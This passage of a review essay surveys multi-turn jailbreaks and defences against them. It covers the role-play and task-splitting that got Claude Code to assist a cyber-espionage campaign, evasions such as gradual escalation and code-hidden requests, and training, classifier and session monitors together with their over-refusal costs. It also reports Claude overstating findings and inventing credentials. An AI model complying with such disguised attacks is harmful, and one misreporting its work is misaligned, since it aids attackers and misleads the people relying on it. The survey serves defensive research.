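Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a more capable attacker, a group that Anthropic detected in September 2025 and believes was sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code against about 30 organisations and succeeded in a handful of cases. Anthropic estimates that Claude carried out 80–90% of the tactical work, with people making the main decisions.

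According to Anthropic, "the key was role-play". The operators claimed to work for legitimate security companies and told Claude that it was helping with defensive tests. Their software also divided the operation into technical tasks that looked legitimate in isolation. The report is good evidence that the two methods together got past Claude's refusal training, but not of how much each contributed. In Chowdhury and colleagues' experiments, the parts of a professional scenario worked much better together than separately, and the same may have been true of these two methods.

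This kind of role-play differs from asking a model to play a detective or a character without rules, because the operators mainly lied about who they were. If a target had really hired them to test its defences, much of the same work would have been acceptable. Claude's failure may therefore have been to accept a false claim it couldn't check, rather than to ignore a harm it had recognised. Training a model to refuse openly malicious requests would do little to prevent this.

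The operators also had trouble with Claude's results, because it frequently overstated its findings and sometimes made things up, including login details that didn't work. A judge that read only Claude's replies might have counted some of these false results as successful attacks. Anthropic eventually detected the campaign because of its sustained activity, which was visible to a monitor following the whole operation even though the individual tasks looked routine.

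## Defences and their costs

Developers can respond to these failures by changing the model or by adding separate systems that monitor its conversations. Either way, they risk blocking harmless requests, weakening the model's other abilities or spending more on computing. Researchers usually test a defence on attacks like the ones they designed it for, so its results on unfamiliar attacks are more informative than its best result.

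### Training on hostile conversations

Several groups have tried to fill the gap in the safety data by training models on hostile conversations. *RED QUEEN* (2024) used conversations in which the user claims to be trying to stop someone else's crime. The researchers collected about 11,200 conversations that had led to harmful replies and paired each harmful reply with a safe one. They then trained Llama 3.1 models on these pairs with direct preference optimisation, which makes the safe reply more likely relative to the harmful one.

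The attack success rate on Llama 3.1 405B fell from 50.2% to 0.1%, while the model's score on a hard test of knowledge and reasoning only fell from 64.5 to 64.2. The test conversations were new but used the same 40 templates as the training data, so the model may have learned to recognise the templates rather than the harm.

*X-Teaming* (2025) introduced a more varied training set, XGuard-Train, which contains 30,000 conversations generated with the automated attack that MT-JailBench calls XTeaming. Where the attack had succeeded, the researchers replaced the harmful replies with refusals. After they trained Llama 3.1 8B on part of this data, the attack's success rate fell from 80.5% to 22.6%, according to the paper's text. The results table instead gives 52.2% for the trained model, with the attack using its full budget of plans and retries.

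The same paper shows that such training can fail to protect against other attacks. SafeMTData is an older training set from the researchers who developed an attack called ActorAttack. Against a model trained on it, ActorAttack succeeded only 8.9% of the time, but X-Teaming's full attack succeeded 93.7% of the time.

*MTSA* (2025) targets gradual escalation more directly. It trains an attacking model and a target model against each other for three rounds and scores a reply by how the rest of the conversation turns out. In the bookshop example, saying which guest had no alibi might look harmless, but it would get a low score if it usually led to the culprit's name two turns later.

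On Zephyr 7B, a small open model, this training reduced the attacking model's success rate from 74.5% to 23.5%. The rates of two attacks from outside the training fell from 43.5% to 12.5% and from 57.5% to 19.5%. Compared with training on the last reply alone, the method processed about 20% more tokens. (The paper says 17%, because it divides the increase by the new total rather than the old one.)

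Its effect on over-refusal is unclear. The paper's table shows wrong refusals falling from 28.3% to 23.1% on XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that can sound dangerous, but the text reports that over-refusal rose by 5.62%.

In *TRACE*, Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026) compared various defences under one set of conditions. They ran seven multi-turn attacks against Llama 3.1 8B with each defence, then measured how often each version fully answered harmless but sensitive-sounding requests. The table gives averages in per cent.

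| Defence | Attack success rate | Harmless requests answered in full |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.9 | 93.0 |
| Safety reminder in the prompt | 44.0 | 61.1 |
| Llama Guard 3, a separate filter | 55.1 | 90.3 |
| Training on XGuard-Train | 44.4 | 87.5 |
| RED QUEEN's training | 37.5 | 78.8 |
| STAIR, which reasons before replying | 31.4 | 53.1 |
| TRACE | 14.5 | 93.3 |

In a comparison run by TRACE's inventors, RED QUEEN's training halved the attack success rate, but one of the seven attacks still succeeded 80.0% of the time. The reduction is useful but far from the near-zero rates in RED QUEEN's own tests. The trained model also answered fewer harmless requests, a drawback that a test of knowledge wouldn't reveal. TRACE did best overall, but its inventors chose how to set up the other defences.

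### Reasoning about the conversation

OpenAI's deliberative alignment, in which models reason about written policies, could help when a model has all the pieces of a harmful request but doesn't recognise that they form one. More reasoning reduced this failure in the experiments with long documents. TRACE applies a similar idea to conversations, using a fixed sequence of steps instead of a company's policies.

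Before each reply, the model lists any signs of manipulation in the conversation, such as gradual escalation or a claim of authority. It then makes the best case that the user means well and the best case that the user means harm, and rates how plausible each is from 1 to 10. It uses these to derive a risk score from 1 to 5. The model should answer normally at a score of 1 or 2, answer cautiously at 3, and decline at 4 or 5.

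Miah and colleagues taught the model this procedure with example conversations annotated by Claude Sonnet 4.5, then with reinforcement learning. The reward penalised the model more for rating a risk one point too low than one point too high. Half of the reward depended on consistency, mainly whether the reply suited the correct action. This emphasis on consistency is a sensible response to the problem Kasu and colleagues found, where a model reasons that it should refuse but complies anyway.

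During attacks, the model flagged signs of manipulation in 4% of first turns and 85% of seventh turns. It flagged almost none at any stage of ordinary harmless conversations. The two attacks that the training hadn't covered each succeeded about 20% of the time. The same training reduced the average attack success rate on Qwen3 8B from 77.0% to 13.8%.

The reasoning added an average of 251 tokens to a harmless turn and 521 to a turn in an attack. Most of the model's other abilities barely changed, though its score on a test of everyday reasoning fell from 80.0 to 78.1. Attackers could still succeed more often by retrying. An automated single-turn attack succeeded on 11.7% of goals within three attempts and 38.3% within ten. Miah and colleagues also warn that attackers may find manipulations beyond the 11 on the model's list or try to interfere with the written assessment.

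OpenAI's safe-completion training scores the model's reply rather than the user's request, so it should help against role framing. A dangerous procedure gets a safety score of 0 whether the user asks for it plainly or has a fictional chemist explain it. The method should also reduce over-refusal, because the model can score well by giving the safe part of an answer.

However, a user can spread the harm over several replies. Each of the bookshop's clues might get a safety score of 1, even though together they identify the culprit. To prevent this, the scorer would have to evaluate each reply together with the earlier ones. Some of the multi-turn attacks in MT-JailBench still succeeded against GPT-5, which OpenAI trained with safe completions.

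### Refusing after a reply has begun

Qi and colleagues trained a model to break off a harmful answer, but they tested it on single requests with the answer already under way. Their results don't show whether the model would also stop at the end of a long escalation. There is reason to doubt that it would, because circuit breakers also act while a model is writing harmful text, and gradual escalation still defeated them more than half the time.

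HARC, which Chua and colleagues published in July 2026, is meant to make a model refuse whenever it detects harm. It changes the model's weights in advance, whereas steering against a persona and limiting persona drift both adjust the hidden states while the model runs.

During training, HARC measures the cosine similarity between the model's hidden states and the harm direction, $p_{\text{harm}}$, and does the same for the refusal direction, $p_{\text{refuse}}$. For a harmful request, the loss is

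$$L = \max(0,\ m - p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\ m - p_{\text{refuse}})$$

where $m$ is the minimum that both should reach. Suppose $m$ is 0.5 and a request with persona framing gives $p_{\text{harm}} = 0.6$ and $p_{\text{refuse}} = 0.1$. The harm term is zero and the refusal term is 0.4, so training strengthens the refusal signal. For harmless requests, the loss penalises any positive value of either similarity. HARC applies the same rule to the average hidden state over the first 32 tokens of the reply, in case the harm becomes apparent only there. Another term keeps the model's answers to harmless requests close to the original ones.

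The average success rate of four attacks fell from 43.0% to 9.2% on Llama 3.1 8B and from 63.2% to 13.3% on Qwen2.5 7B. Wrong refusals on XSTest also fell, from 10.9% to 3.5% on Llama and from 9.1% to 2.6% on Qwen. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same data also lowered Llama's attack success rate, to 15.7%, but raised its wrong refusals to 23.9%. Another method, RepBend, reduced the attack success rate on Qwen to 1.9%, but the model then refused every harmless prompt in XSTest, so a low attack success rate is not enough to judge a defence without its over-refusal rate.

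HARC strengthens the link between two signals but can't create a harm signal where the model has none. It helped least when the request was hidden in computer code, where the attack success rate on Llama fell only from 35.0% to 29.0%. The main tests didn't include gradual escalation. If the hidden states look less harmful as a conversation escalates, as Bullwinkel and colleagues' probes suggested, HARC may have too little signal to work with. Anyone who can retrain the model can undo the protection with about 160 harmful examples, which matters for open models but not for those that users can only reach through a company's service.

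### Classifiers that read the whole exchange

A separate classifier can block a harmful reply even when the conversation has led the model to write it. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., January 2025) describes such a system, built at Anthropic. The researchers wrote a list of rules, called a constitution, about permitted and forbidden content. For example, the rules for chemical weapons allow high-school chemistry but not the purification of restricted chemicals. The researchers used language models to generate examples of both kinds of content, then trained one classifier to check the user's input and another to check the model's output.

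In automated tests, Claude refused 14% of jailbreak attempts without the classifiers and more than 95% with them. The classifiers raised the share of refused requests on claude.ai by 0.38 percentage points and increased computing costs by 23.7%.

Neither of the two classifiers in the earlier system checked the whole exchange, and a harmful reply can look innocent without the user's question. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the pair with a single classifier that checks the reply in the context of the conversation as the model writes it.

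This was safer but used 50% more compute than the old pair, so they put a lighter check in front of it. In the final version, the first check is a probe that uses the hidden states Claude has already computed, so it adds almost no extra compute. It passes about 5.5% of traffic to the full classifier, and the system combines the two scores to decide whether to block the reply.

Training the probe raised a problem that also applies to gradual escalation. A harmful conversation often begins harmlessly, so a probe that learns to call every part of it harmful will raise false alarms on ordinary openings. Cunningham and colleagues therefore weighted each position $t$ in the text by

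$$w_t = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

where $z_t$ is the probe's current harm score, averaged over 16 tokens. If an opening scores −2 and a later passage scores 3, the weights are about 0.7% and 99.3%. The probe learns almost entirely from the later passage and can go on treating the opening as harmless.

The table compares the versions. A serious vulnerability is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight target questions, with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

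| System | Computing cost (old pair = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities found | Production traffic refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073 |
| One classifier for the exchange | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036 |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050 |

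The reduction in cost is large and clear. It is less certain that the last system is safer than the old pair. At the old pair's rate, we would expect about 3.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts, with roughly a 12% chance of finding one or none. The evidence is stronger for the three newer systems together, which had 8 vulnerabilities where the old rate predicts about 19, although the questions and the rewards for attackers changed between tests.

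Cunningham and colleagues compare the final system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025. Their own version of the old pair refused only 0.073% of requests, so the new design improved the rate much less than that comparison suggests. Still, refusing one request in 2,000 is low, and the figure comes from a month of real use rather than a set of tricky prompts.

The classifiers cover only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They would not protect a suicidal user or a target of fraud unless Anthropic wrote and tested rules for those subjects, where the line between help and harm may be harder to draw. Even for weapons, expert testers outside the main programme found attacks on the two-classifier version that worked across the target questions, though this took considerable effort and automated tools.

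### False alarms in real conversations

Sheta and colleagues reported in September 2026 that their gradient-based detector, which had failed to pick out automated escalations, did better on jailbreak conversations written by people. This difference is a reason for caution about monitors that have not been tested on real traffic.

The detector's accuracy depended on the harmless conversations used to test it. Against polished conversations that another model had written about subjects such as cooking and travel, it ranked a human-written jailbreak as more harmful 98% of the time. Against real chats, this fell to 76%. Using the alarm threshold from the first test, the detector wrongly flagged 8.7% of the artificial chats and 90.9% of the real ones. Real users write about upsetting subjects, play roles and paste in strange text, and some of this looks like an attack.

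With its best settings, the detector could catch 51% of human-written jailbreaks while wrongly flagging 10% of real chats. If 10 of 10,000 conversations were attacks, it would catch about five and raise 999 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 200 would be correct. On Llama 3.1 8B, scoring more of the conversation at once made the results worse, probably because the harmless messages diluted the signal. On Qwen2.5 7B, using the full history worked best, though no setting worked well.

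A monitor could instead raise an alarm when the refusal signal is low, since many jailbreaks lower it. But the signal is also low in most harmless chats, because they contain nothing to refuse. A programmer who asks for help sorting a list and a novelist who wants a sadder ending would both set off the alarm. Chua and colleagues' measurements on Llama 3.1 8B, taken before the model replied, show how little one can learn from the refusal signal alone.

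| Request | Harm signal | Refusal signal |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, asked plainly | Strong | Strong |
| Harmless | Weak | Weak |
| Harmful, with persona framing | Strong | Weak |
| Harmful, reworded | Weak | Strong |
| Harmful, hidden in computer code | Weak | Weak |

The last three rows describe successful attacks. An alarm that goes off when the harm signal is strong and the refusal signal is weak would ignore most harmless chats and catch the persona attacks, but it would miss the reworded requests and those hidden in code. Before the reply began, the code attacks looked almost the same as harmless requests. Chua and colleagues could distinguish them better once the reply had begun, so it makes sense to monitor the reply as well as the request.

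### Watching messages, conversations and accounts

How much a monitor can detect also depends on how much text it checks. In their review of multi-turn jailbreaks, Siyuan Li and colleagues distinguish between monitoring single turns, whole sessions and several linked sessions. A turn-level monitor at the bookshop would catch a customer who asks for the culprit's name. Detecting that four innocent questions together identify the culprit would require a session-level monitor, or one that links chats if the customer asked each question in a new chat.

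Some turn-level checks are still useful. *Evaluating and Mitigating Contextual Vulnerabilities in LLMs* proposes "pretext stripping", in which the system re-evaluates the last request without the earlier conversation. A misleading story or friendly history then can't affect the evaluation, but the system also loses the evidence it needs when the last message is harmless by itself, as in the bookshop, or refers back to something earlier.

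Ma, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *THRD*, designed a session-level monitor that doesn't require any retraining. A language model rates the risk of the current message from 1 to 5. Other checks judge whether the conversation is heading towards harm and whether the model's last reply may have helped. The monitor combines them as

$$F = R + \left(1 - \frac{R-1}{4}\right) H$$

where $R$ is the rating of the current message and $H$ is the concern carried over from the previous turn. If $H$ is 2, a message rated 1 gets a total of 3, a message rated 3 gets 4, and a message rated 5 stays at 5. The history therefore counts most when the current message looks innocent. The monitor adds a penalty if the total hasn't fallen over three turns, and it refuses once the total passes a threshold.

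In tests on Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3 8B, the monitor cut the success rate of two multi-turn attacks from 73–100% to 0.2–4.0%. For more than 70% of the attacks, the first refusal came in the second turn or later, so checking only the opening message would have missed them. Wrong refusals on XSTest rose by 2.8 percentage points on both models, mainly because the monitor reacted to single words, such as "kill" in a question about stopping a computer process.

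That figure probably understates how much the monitor disrupts harmless conversations, since XSTest consists of single prompts and the monitor refuses everything in a conversation after its first refusal. If it had a 1% chance of a false alarm each turn, it would wrongly shut down about 26% of harmless conversations within 30 turns. Ma and colleagues accept this because they consider a missed attack worse than a false alarm. That may be reasonable for a system that handles dangerous information, but not for one that talks to people in distress, who could lose access to help after one misunderstood sentence.

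Most of the evidence on over-refusal has the same gap. TRACE, MTSA and HARC all have figures from XSTest or similar collections of single prompts, but a defended model could pass these tests and still refuse harmless requests by the twentieth turn of a conversation about a crime novel. Anthropic's figures from production traffic are better in this respect, though an average over all traffic could hide a much higher over-refusal rate among biologists or chemists.

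Linking several sessions would help against people who divide a harmful project among separate chats, as the attackers in Talos's logs did. It would also reduce users' privacy more than running a classifier on one conversation, which processes only text the model has to process anyway. To link conversations, a company has to keep them, or at least notes about them, and connect them to the same person or account.

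Records of users' conversations would be sensitive even if no employee read them, because people tell chatbots about their health, relationships and employers. A security breach or a court order could expose the records, and a company could attribute one person's suspicious questions to someone else who shares the account. A company also cannot see what a user asks another company's model. OpenAI's short notes about earlier safety concerns keep less information than full transcripts would, but they may omit the detail that would show a later request to be harmless.
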